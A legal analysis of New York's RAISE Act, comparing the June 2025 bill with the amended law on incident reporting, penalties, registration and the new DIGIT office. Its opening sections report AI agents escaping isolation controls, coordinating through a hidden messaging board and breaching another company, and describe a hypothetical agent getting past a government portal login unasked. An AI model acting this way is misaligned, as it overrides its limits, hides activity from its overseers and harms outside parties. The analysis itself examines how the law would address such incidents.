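In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The June 2025 bill was already inactive and the amended law does not apply until January 2027, so this analysis covers how each text would have treated the breach.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained access to outside systems. The main model involved was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to analyze the agents' behavior between 7 and 13 July, published a 91-page report. The report focuses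 on how the agents used a secret messaging board to work together on the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The assumptions here are that the research model passed the relevant thresholds and operated at least partly in New York, and that the breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

**Under the June 2025 bill**, OpenAI would probably have had to report. The agents did things no user had requested, and the controls meant to isolate them failed. The dispute would have been over whether this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have pointed out that it had reduced the safeguards for the evaluation, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. But the bill covered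 harm from a developer's own use of a model as well as from models it released. Agents that break out of isolation and attack another company are good evidence that a similar model could do much more damage.

The bill might also have required a report before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the start of this behavior to more than two months before the incident. Each earlier breakout could have been a separate safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. If an engineer had read an alert and moved on, the company had probably learned enough to start the 72 hours, but it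 had not if nobody had noticed.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the events of the breach from an OpenAI conference presentation. After an internal investigation, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that they had already been revoked, and realized that its own agents were responsible. A rule that required certainty would have started the 72-hour clock with that exchange, but the bill's reasonable-belief trigger might have started it earlier, when investigators had enough facts to suspect an incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, so the 72 hours would have ended by 24 July at the latest.

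Under the amended law, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the deception clause, because on the assumptions above nobody was injured and no catastrophe occurred. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through its controls without deceiving it, since exploiting a security flaw, like picking a lock, is not lying. The attorney general could respond that a secret messaging board conceals activity from the company responsible for monitoring it. That argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether the agents meant to hide the board or just found a channel that OpenAI wasn't monitoring.

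The exception for evaluations would probably not help OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and these tests measured hacking skill. The attorney general would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends) as of security, which would help the attorney general make that case.

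So a developer might not have to report an event in which its agents escaped isolation, organized themselves and attacked another company. That is close to the kind of loss of control the law is about, and the duty to report it should not depend on whether breaking out of isolation counts as deceptive.

California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026 and has the same definition, so OpenAI faced the same question under that law, with a 15-day deadline. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially. California exempts those reports from its public records law, so a records request would not show whether OpenAI filed one.

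New York could also get the information from the regular summaries of internal-use risk, but more slowly. According to the National Law Review's guide, DFS wants these within 30 days after each quarter ends, so the summary for a quarter with a mid-July breach would be due by 30 October. It would cover the breach only if the company had assessed the risks the breach revealed.

### An incident discovered two months later

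In a hypothetical second case in June, an agent working for a customer, without being asked, gets past the login page of a foreign government's health insurance portal and looks at some records. The developer finds this in its logs on 10 August and informs the authorities on 10 September.

The delay between June and August would not violate either version of the law, because the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. The portal's location abroad does not matter either, since both versions apply to any frontier model that operates partly in New York, wherever it does damage.

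Under the June 2025 bill, this counted as behavior no user had requested. If getting past the login showed an increased risk of critical harm, the report was due by 13 August and the developer filed it four weeks late. If the agent had only opened a page the government had left unprotected by mistake, the evidence of increased risk would have been weak and the developer might not have had to report anything.

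Under the amended law, the developer would not have had to report the incident, because nobody was injured and the agent deceived the portal, if anyone, and not its developer. The quarterly summaries would not have covered it either, because they are limited to a company's internal use of its models and this agent was working for a customer. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 25 August, but California uses the same definition and would not have required a report. In both states the 10 September disclosure would have been voluntary.

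This case and the July breach both involve a model acting outside its instructions without hurting anyone. Such events are likely to become more common as companies give agents more to do. The bill's definition would have covered many of them, but it would also have led to arguments over what counts as increased risk.

### Who receives the reports, and who can see them

Under the June 2025 bill, every report would have gone to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Under the amended law, reports go to DIGIT, which must review those from developers. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies, taking into account factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing danger. It must also "consider" sending them to the attorney general.

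Only the attorney general can sue over a late or missing incident report, but the attorney general no longer automatically receives these reports. DIGIT will presumably pass on the serious ones. The homeland security division no longer automatically receives them either, and the amended law does not mention the division, although WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* lists it among the agencies that Hochul brought together to implement the act.

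New York has broader power to share incident reports than California. California may send them to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York's DIGIT may send them to "other governmental entities", which would include other states, and may also share the summaries of internal-use risk. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they share a report, while in New York this is optional. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial regulation platform as a secure channel between states.

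Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, an option the June 2025 bill did not provide. The office may review these reports but does not have to. Company staff or outside researchers could use this channel if they find something the developer has not reported, though the act does not guarantee them anonymity.

Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which lets people request government records. The June 2025 bill had no such exemption, so a journalist could have requested an incident report from the attorney general. The state could have withheld it only under the law's ordinary exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and information that could endanger lives. The new exemption makes companies more willing to be frank, but it leaves the public to rely on what DIGIT chooses to disclose.

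The exemption has two limits. First, it covers a report "of a critical safety incident". Near misses usually fall outside that definition, so a company that voluntarily reports one may not be protected. That gives companies a reason not to volunteer reports the law doesn't require. Second, the exemption applies only in New York, so once DIGIT sends a report to a federal agency or another state, the records law there applies instead.

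DIGIT's annual reports, due from 1 January 2028, must include anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's equivalent reports start a year earlier. DIGIT's reports go to the governor, the legislature's leaders and the heads of two committees. Section 1422 does not require DIGIT to publish them, although WRFA calls them public and the state seems to intend them to be.

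Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few developers. If DIGIT receives two reports in a year and one involves an event reported in the newspapers, readers will know which company filed it. The office may have to choose between publishing details that identify a company and publishing only totals, which would be of little use to readers.

### Following a federal rule instead

Unlike the June 2025 bill, the amended law lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard. DIGIT can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the standard is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its requirements for incident reports are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. The developer must declare that it intends to use this route. DIGIT must revoke a designation if the standard stops meeting the conditions for it.

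The arrangement comes from SB 53, but New York added a requirement. A developer that uses the federal route must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. In California, the developer does not have to send the state anything.

"Substantially equivalent" will be hard to apply. A federal rule with a 96-hour deadline might qualify. It would be harder to defend treating a rule with California's 15-day deadline as equivalent, since New York's legislators specifically rejected that deadline. A rule could also have a longer deadline but a broader definition of an incident, and the statute gives DIGIT no method for weighing the two.

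The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has four triggers for an incident report, according to the article *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of them require no harm: unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer and loss of control. Under that definition, both the stolen weights and the July breach would probably be reportable.

If Congress passed such a bill and DIGIT designated it, a developer that chose to follow the federal standard would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. Failing to report would violate both federal and New York law, because under the amended act a developer that breaches the designated standard also breaches the act. A developer that stayed with New York's definition would avoid that second liability but would have to file separate reports in Albany and Washington.

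## Penalties: from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million

The June 2025 bill let the attorney general seek up to $10 million from a developer for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The amended law lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million. It also drops the attorney general's express power to ask a court to stop a violation. For the richest developers, that change probably matters more than the smaller fines, because those companies earn $30 million in a few hours.

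Hochul's Redline would have set a single limit of $1 million for any violation, according to David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect. Legislators then negotiated a limit of $3 million for repeat violations, down from $30 million in the original bill, while the limit for first violations stayed at $1 million. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported the agreed figures when she signed the bill in December.

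The sponsors' announcement, published by the New York State Senate, lists among the law's achievements that it "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations". That is an increase over California's law, but a tenth of the $30 million limit in the bill the sponsors passed in June.

All these figures are maximums, so a court could fine a company much less, such as $20,000 for a report that arrived two hours late. Under both versions the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but neither defines severity or lists factors such as intent, delay or harm. DWT describes "fines starting at $1 million", but $1 million is the maximum for a first violation.

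### What the attorney general can sue over

In the New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill, the penalties applied to any violation of section 1421, which contained every duty a large developer had. Section 1427 of the amended law instead lists four failures by a large frontier developer:

- It does not publish or send a compliant document that the law requires.
- It makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits.
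- It does not report an incident as required.
- It does not comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The list covers most of the law, but not all of it. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but destroying it sooner is not on the list, and neither is skipping the annual review of the framework. But every framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, so a company that skipped the review would probably be violating its own framework.

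The attorney general could also argue that a company that never registers has failed to send a required document, and seek up to $1 million on top of the state office's fine of $1,000 a day.

Large frontier developers may still argue that someone or something else was responsible for a harm. The argument will rarely be a complete defense, because none of the four failures requires anyone to have been hurt. If a company reports a fatal incident three weeks late, the report is late whether the company or a hacker caused the death. Blaming the hacker might persuade the court that the violation was less severe. The argument would have been more useful under the June 2025 bill, because a case about the release ban would have depended on what the model was likely to cause.

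Neither version lets private citizens sue over a violation, but someone injured by a model could cite the violation as evidence in a negligence case. New York courts can treat the breach of a statute that sets a specific safety duty as negligence in itself, though a developer would argue that a duty to publish a document is not a specific safety duty.

### Duties without a fine

Section 1427 provides a penalty only when a large frontier developer breaks the rules, even where a rule also binds smaller ones.

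Suppose a lab with $200 million in revenue loses control of a frontier model, a person dies, and the lab tells nobody. The lab has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot recover anything from it under section 1427. If the lab's revenue the year before had been $501 million, the attorney general could have recovered up to $1 million. DWT's alert lists the fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, so a reader could miss this gap.

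The drafters took the list of failures from SB 53, which also limits its penalties to large developers. A $1 million fine would be less than 1 percent of the cost of training one frontier model on rented H100 chips at October 2026 prices. This weakens one possible defense of the limit, that a fine could cripple a small company.

### Can a court still order a developer to stop?

The June 2025 bill let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as money. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. A declaratory judgment is a ruling on what the law requires, without an order. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the codified text of section 1427, provides for neither.

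Two summaries from January 2026, Burgher Gray's *New Yorks Raise Act A Critical Assessment* (2026) and the article by Palfreyman, pair the new $1 million and $3 million limits with the old power to seek court orders, but no version of the law contains both.

The attorney general may be able to get a court order under other New York laws, but this is unsettled. The most promising is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone whose business commits repeated or persistent illegal acts. Under that section, conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated, so one misleading safety claim on a widely read website might be enough. Section 349 of the General Business Law also lets the attorney general stop deceptive business practices. Because section 349 protects consumers, it would fit a misleading advertisement better than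 a misleading letter to a regulator.

Under section 1424 of the amended law, the RAISE Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (New York State Senate, text of S8828).

Developers would reply that the legislature removed an express power to seek injunctions. Lawmakers also knew how to write such a power, since the state's child data protection law, which Gounardes also sponsored, expressly allows the attorney general to "enjoin any violation" (New York State Senate, *General Business (GBS) CHAPTER 20, ARTICLE 39-FF*).

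In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would let the attorney general seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. Developers could also argue that nobody would propose this power if it already existed. But that inference is weak, because the proposed orders could stop conduct that is dangerous but currently legal.

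The attorney general has the better argument overall. Section 63(12) exists to provide remedies that other statutes lack, and deleting a remedy from one law does not repeal another. But no court has ruled on this, and the amended law does not take effect until January 2027. In *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the attorney general's new AI unit to use existing laws alongside the RAISE Act, so a test case is plausible.

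Even a successful case under section 63(12) would not restore the release ban, because the section applies to illegal acts and releasing a dangerous model is no longer illegal in itself. A court could order a company to publish a missing report, correct a false statement or keep a promise in its framework, which might mean delaying a release until promised tests were done.

Section 63(12) may also be the main way to enforce the law against smaller developers, whose violations are illegal but carry no fine under section 1427.

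Losing declaratory relief matters much less, because New York's rules of civil procedure already allow its trial courts to declare the parties' rights in a genuine legal dispute.

### One violation or many?

The total a company could owe depends on how courts count violations, and the amended law does not specify a method. Missing transparency reports are the easiest to count. The law requires a report for each new frontier model, so each missing report looks like a separate violation.

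Suppose a large frontier developer releases four models in a year without reports and also fails to report one incident. That makes five violations, and the most it could owe is:

$1 million + (4 × $3 million) = $13 million.

The developer could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it happens after a court has found an earlier one. On that reading, each of the five violations has a limit of $1 million, and the total falls to $5 million. The attorney general would answer that "subsequent" just means later. That is the more natural meaning, but courts often read penalty provisions narrowly.

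Violations that continue over time are harder to count. If a company goes 100 days without publishing a framework, that may be one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If each day is a separate violation, the maximum is $298 million.

The wording favors the lower figure, because section 1428, on registration, sets a fine "for each day" a company fails to file, while section 1427 has no such phrase. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the RAISE Act 2.0 would charge up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. The new bill's sponsors apparently do not expect courts to read daily fines into the current law.

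Breaches of a framework can be hard to count. If a company promised 12 safety tests for every model and then released three models without running any, it could have failed to comply with its framework once, three times or 36 times. If courts counted each skipped test, companies would have one more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### The limits measured in hours of revenue

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A run rate is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year. At $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $154,000 a minute, or $3 million in about 19 minutes.

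PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's revenue run rate near $50 billion. The table also includes a company at the $500 million threshold for large frontier developers.

| Annual revenue | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million | $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $81 billion | 6 minutes | 19 minutes | 65 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| OpenAI, about $50 billion | 11 minutes | 32 minutes | 1.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
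| A company at the threshold, $500 million | 18 hours | 2.2 days | 7.3 days | 22 days |

Run rates can overstate a growing company's revenue, but Anthropic's actual revenue gives a similar result. PYMNTS reports $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Anthropic took in $3 million in about 24 minutes and $30 million in about 3.9 hours.

The limits are fixed in dollars, so they shrink relative to a company's revenue as it grows. In May 2026, Anthropic put its revenue run rate at $47 billion. At that rate, $3 million was about 34 minutes of revenue and $30 million was about 5.6 hours. Five months later, each amount took about two-fifths less time to earn.

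The AI Alliance's campaign against the June 2025 bill called its penalties "steep", and for some companies they were. A lab with $20 million in annual revenue that had spent enough on training to be covered could have owed $10 million, half a year's revenue, for a first violation. For Anthropic, the same fine is about an hour's revenue. A limit set as a percentage of revenue would have avoided fines that were too heavy for small labs and too light for large ones. Lawmakers adopted revenue as the test for which companies have the full set of duties but did not use it to set the fines.

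### California and the European Union

Cooley confirms that the $1 million limit in California's SB 53 is the same for first and repeat offenses, so New York's penalties are higher only from the second violation onward. A developer with five violations could owe $13 million in New York and $5 million in California. A company with no earlier violations that hid one reportable incident from both states would face at most $2 million in total.

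Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

| | June 2025 bill | Amended law | SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
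| Limit, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Limit, later violation | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Grows with revenue | No | No | No | Yes |
| Express power to stop a release | Yes, by court order | No | No | Yes, by the Commission |

PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Its 2025 revenue was therefore below $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is less than $168 million. If its 2026 revenue were $50 billion, the European limit for a fine in 2027 would be 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's limit for a repeat violation.

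The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### A cost of doing business?

A company can treat a fine as an expense if breaking the rule earns it more than the fine. Suppose a company of Anthropic's size has promised in its framework to finish a risk assessment before releasing a new model. Skipping the assessment would let the company release the model a week earlier, and the model would add 5 percent to revenue.

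One week at an $81 billion run rate brings in about $1.55 billion, so the extra revenue is about $78 million. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. If computing cost the same share of the extra revenue, the company would have about $32 million left after paying for computing.

The maximum fine would take about 3 percent of that gain for a first violation and about 9 percent for a repeat violation. The June 2025 bill's maximums of $10 million and $30 million would have taken about 31 and 94 percent. Under that bill, a court could also have stopped the early release, which would have removed the gain altogether. All of these fines deter less because a violation might go undetected.

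The smaller fines are partly defensible. Under the June version, the worst violation was releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass death, and a $30 million limit was arguably low for that. The violations that remain after the amendments mostly involve documents, reports and statements. A $1 million limit is reasonable for a late report on a minor incident, but much harder to defend for a company that deliberately hides a serious one.

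Supporters of low limits can also reply that companies fear other consequences more than fines. A lawsuit by the attorney general is public, even when the incident report behind it is confidential. Corporate customers and insurers may ask for proof that a developer follows its safety plan, and their contracts may let them leave if it doesn't. Losing one large customer could easily cost more than $3 million. Anthropic also faces pressure because it is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over misleading statements.

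AI incidents can also lead to new regulation, and the sponsors of the RAISE Act 2.0 have already cited recent ones to justify tougher rules. But new rules apply to the whole industry, so a company that skimps on safety keeps all the profit from doing so while its competitors share the cost of complying. The prospect of regulation therefore deters each company less than it should.

Fear of publicity gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to hide those that happen. New York's confidentiality rules weaken the reason to hide them, and a cover-up that came out later would probably damage a company more than the original incident. Still, a company that expects nobody to find out has little to lose under this law, because the maximum penalty for hiding a first incident is $1 million.

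## The new state office, company registration and rulemaking power

The June 2025 bill relied on the attorney general and the state's homeland security division and gave neither the power to write rules. The amended law creates a dedicated office that registers the largest AI developers and can require more reports from them than the statute does. These developers fund the office. California's SB 53 creates no equivalent office. But the New York office cannot refuse to register a company because its models are dangerous, and it could not restore the release ban by rule.

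The New York State Senate's text of S8828 calls the regulator "the office", a unit of the Department of Financial Services (DFS) that reports to the department's superintendent. The law does not mention DIGIT, which Hochul proposed a week after lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that DIGIT would oversee a range of state AI rules. An analysis in the National Law Review lists social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots among the subjects of the laws DIGIT would coordinate. The RAISE Act is therefore only one of its responsibilities. The state could give the act to a different office within DFS without changing the law, but not to another department.

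### What a company must file

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. Smaller frontier developers do not have to file.

The statement must give:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under
- its principal place of business and each office it has in New York
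- its main owners
- three people who can answer questions from the office or other government bodies

A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from the shares, even if someone else holds them on paper. A publicly traded company must list only those who own 50 percent or more.

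If a private lab's founder owns 12 percent of it, an investment fund owns 6 percent, and another fund sold an 8 percent stake three years ago, the lab must list all three. If the lab then goes public and nobody owns half of it, it has no owners to list. The public loses little information, because federal securities law already requires most investors with more than 5 percent of a listed company to disclose their stakes.

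A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes or the information it filed changes materially. A private lab that takes on a new 5 percent investor would probably have to file again, so a company that raises money several times a year could be filing just as often.

The section has no grace period for companies that become large frontier developers. If a developer's revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and needs a statement on file that day, probably before its accountants have finished the year's figures. A company close to the threshold would be wise to file early, if the office accepts early filings.

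The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts' details. It does not have to publish the lists of owners. But the amended law exempts only incident reports and internal-use summaries from the Freedom of Information Law, not disclosure statements. A journalist could request a disclosure statement, and the state could withhold any of it only under the ordinary exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal privacy.

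### Registration is not a safety test

The office has much less power than a licensing agency, although a ban on operating without a filing resembles a licensing system. DFS examines applicants for virtual currency licenses and can refuse them, but Section 1428 contains no procedure for approving a disclosure statement, rejecting it on safety grounds or revoking it later.

A company must renew its statement even if its model is harmless, and forgetting to do so breaks the law. A company that files its statement, pays its share and meets the law's other requirements can lawfully operate a model that failed every safety test.

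The word "assess" in the official announcements may have confused readers. When Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, the governor's office announced that the new state office "will assess large frontier developers", which sounds like a safety evaluation. Under section 1428, developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares", meaning DFS will bill them. WRFA's list of a registered company's obligations uses "assessments" for these bills and also for the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

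### Dividing the office's costs

The bills cover all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the law does not specify in proportion to what. DFS could divide the costs equally, by revenue, by the number of frontier models or in some other way.

Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, including computer systems and staff. Suppose DFS recovered all of it from three companies, using annual revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic, $50 billion for OpenAI and just over $500 million for a third developer:

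| Company | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.5 million | $6.4 million |
| OpenAI | $3.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Third developer | $3.5 million | $40,000 |

More than three companies will probably register, which would reduce every share, but the method of dividing the costs still matters a great deal to the smallest company. In this example, an equal share would cost it about 0.7 percent of its revenue every year, which is more than the maximum penalty for a repeat violation of the act. Dividing the costs in proportion to revenue would be fairer and would fit the law's use of revenue to decide who has to register. It would also require companies to tell DFS what they earn, which the statute does not list among the contents of the disclosure statement.

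### What happens if a company does not file

After notice and a hearing, the office may fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which Anthropic earns in less than three minutes. The attorney general might seek a larger penalty for the missing document, as the previous section explained.

The daily fine does not apply to a company that files but does not pay its share. Instead, the office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed." This could mean that the company pays only what it already owed, with no extra charge for paying late, or that it owes a penalty on top of the original bill, doubling the total. The text's term for these amounts, "civil penalties, fees, and costs", fits either reading.

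The penalty clause also has two drafting slips. It refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law does not define, and it covers operating "in part in New York State", while the prohibition covers operating "in whole or in part". Under a literal reading, a company that operated only in New York could escape the fine, though a court would probably not accept that reading.

The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register. The state might seek a court order. The amended law does not expressly let the office shut down an unregistered developer, but operating without a statement is itself illegal, so the attorney general could try to stop the developer under section 63(12) of the Executive Law. Oddly, the state would then have a clearer case for halting a safe model whose developer never filed a statement than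 for halting a dangerous model whose developer had filed one.

### How far the office's rules could go

Section 1429 contains two powers. The first allows the office to adopt regulations to implement the act "as needed". This would let it settle many of the uncertainties described in earlier sections, such as what counts as a single incident or when a partly trained model becomes a frontier model.

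Second, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would make AI safer or more transparent. The section gives three examples but does not limit the office to them: providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

The office's power to "consider" a requirement is better read as including the power to adopt it as a regulation. A developer could argue that the office may only consider it, but that reading would make the sentence pointless, because an agency needs no permission to think about something. The conditions attached to the power also make sense only if the office can act on its conclusions.

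New York courts still limit what agencies can do with broad powers. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. One of the court's reasons was that legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such restrictions. In 2014, the court relied on that decision to reject New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

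Those cases would make it very hard for DIGIT to restore the release ban, because the legislature passed the ban and then repealed it, and because a ban on releasing a model is not a reporting or publication requirement. They would also make it very hard for DIGIT to require the "kill switches" that Hochul was considering in September, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Requiring these mechanisms, which isolate or shut down a model that is out of control, would almost certainly take a new law.

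The office has a much better chance of restoring some of the information that the amendments removed:

| Part of the June 2025 bill | Could DIGIT restore it by rule? |
|---|---|
| Sending the safety plan to the state | Yes, section 1429 mentions it |
| Giving the state a nearly unredacted plan | Probably |
| Detailed test results | Probably, as a reporting requirement |
| Reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt | Probably, but developers could challenge it |
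| Release ban | No |
| $10 million and $30 million penalties | No |
| Attorney general's express power to seek court orders | No |

The amended law lets a developer redact documents that it publishes under section 1421. That right would not clearly apply to a copy sent privately to DIGIT, so DIGIT could receive a nearly unredacted plan.

Stolen weights are the most important case. DIGIT cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers weight theft only if it results in death or injury, but it could require a separate report whenever someone steals a model's weights. Developers would object that legislators replaced the broader definition in the June 2025 bill. DIGIT could reply that legislators also expressly allowed it to add reporting requirements, and that this one would only make developers provide information. DIGIT has the stronger argument, though it would be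 weaker if DIGIT tried to restore the whole list from the June bill.

Confidentiality would be a problem for both kinds of report. An agency cannot create an exemption from the Freedom of Information Law by regulation, so only the ordinary exemptions would protect a theft report or a private copy of a framework. Developers would probably raise this problem first.

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a document required "under this article", and a reporting rule adopted under section 1429 arguably creates such a requirement. DIGIT could therefore add to the list of documents that large developers can be fined up to $3 million each for failing to provide, though it cannot impose the fines itself. Section 1429 does not limit new reporting requirements to large developers, so smaller developers could also have to send reports, but they would face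 no penalty under section 1427 for failing to.

The registration form gives the office another way to collect information. Section 1428 requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the list of names, owners and contacts is a minimum. DIGIT could ask each company how many frontier models it has and which of them it uses internally. A company that refused to answer would not have a complete statement, and a company without one is not allowed to operate.

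An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) said the December agreement gave DFS power to oversee certain developers, though less broadly than the sponsors had hoped. The final text supports this. The office can demand a great deal of information, but the act does not let it inspect a company's premises, question its staff under oath or test its models. DFS examines banks and insurers under the banking and insurance laws, but the RAISE Act, which is part of the general business law, does not extend those examination powers to AI developers.

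### The same job in California

California gave the equivalent work to its Office of Emergency Services, which prepares the state for earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters.

| Power | DIGIT | California's Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports and internal-use summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Register developers | Yes | No |
| Recover its costs from developers | Yes, through DFS | No |
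| Fine developers | $1,000 a day for registration failures | No |
| Accept a federal standard for incident reports | Yes, by regulation | Yes, by regulation |
| Add reporting requirements | Yes | No |
| First annual report | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

California's yearly review of its definitions can lead only to recommendations, so if incident reports miss too much, the state will need a new statute to collect more information. New York can start with a regulation, a significant advantage when models change between legislative sessions.

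The rulemaking power is an advantage only if DIGIT uses it. The act does not require the office to adopt rules and sets no deadline for doing so. Outside emergencies, a New York agency must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days, so a rule proposed in December 2026 could not be final when the law takes effect.

### Preparations in late 2026

The state opened the RAISE Portal, the registration website, on 10 November 2026. DFS directs large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, when section 1428 takes effect. No company could violate the section before then, although some reports, including WRFA's and Infobae's September accounts, describe registration as compulsory from November.

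DFS has also published guidance, which sets a 30-day deadline for quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, according to The National Law Review's compliance guide. The first quarter under the law ends on 31 March 2027, so the first summaries would be due by 30 April. The statute sets no due date, and guidance does not bind companies as a regulation does, so a company that filed on 10 May would be ignoring the department's instructions but might not be violating the act.

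The guide, written after 17 November, relies on the statute and this guidance, and it mentions no proposed regulations. When the portal launched, news coverage named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register but did not report that either had done so. The act sets no date for the first public list of registered companies.

On 21 September, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA reports that he was DIGIT's first full-time hire, that more would follow in the coming weeks and months, and that DFS employees with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. Finance.ua reports that Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company, and that the state had not announced how many people the office would employ.

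Attorney General Letitia James announced her own unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act when the law takes effect, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. Crowell & Moring reports that the unit is part of the attorney general's Economic Justice Division and will also advise on other investigations and develop policy proposals. The unit covers scams, privacy and online safety as well as frontier models.

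Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the ASSET Unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November and that the attorney general had urged AI workers in September to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Such tips could matter a lot under this law because DIGIT will depend mainly on what companies choose to put in their reports and has no inspectors to find out what they omitted.

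### Is a financial regulator the right choice?

The best argument for DFS is that it already does similar work. Since 2017 it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has years of experience with the same deadline. It has also built up supervision of a new technology before. In testimony published by the New York State Assembly, the official who had led its oversight of virtual currency companies described tripling the team's staff, issuing 11 pieces of guidance and collecting more than $200 million in enforcement actions.

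The comparison overstates the new office's power, because DFS collected the $200 million using licensing and examination powers that DIGIT lacks. DFS can pass on its experience of running registrations, writing rules and reading compliance documents. Most of DIGIT's work is of this kind, and Gilman's background looks well suited to it.

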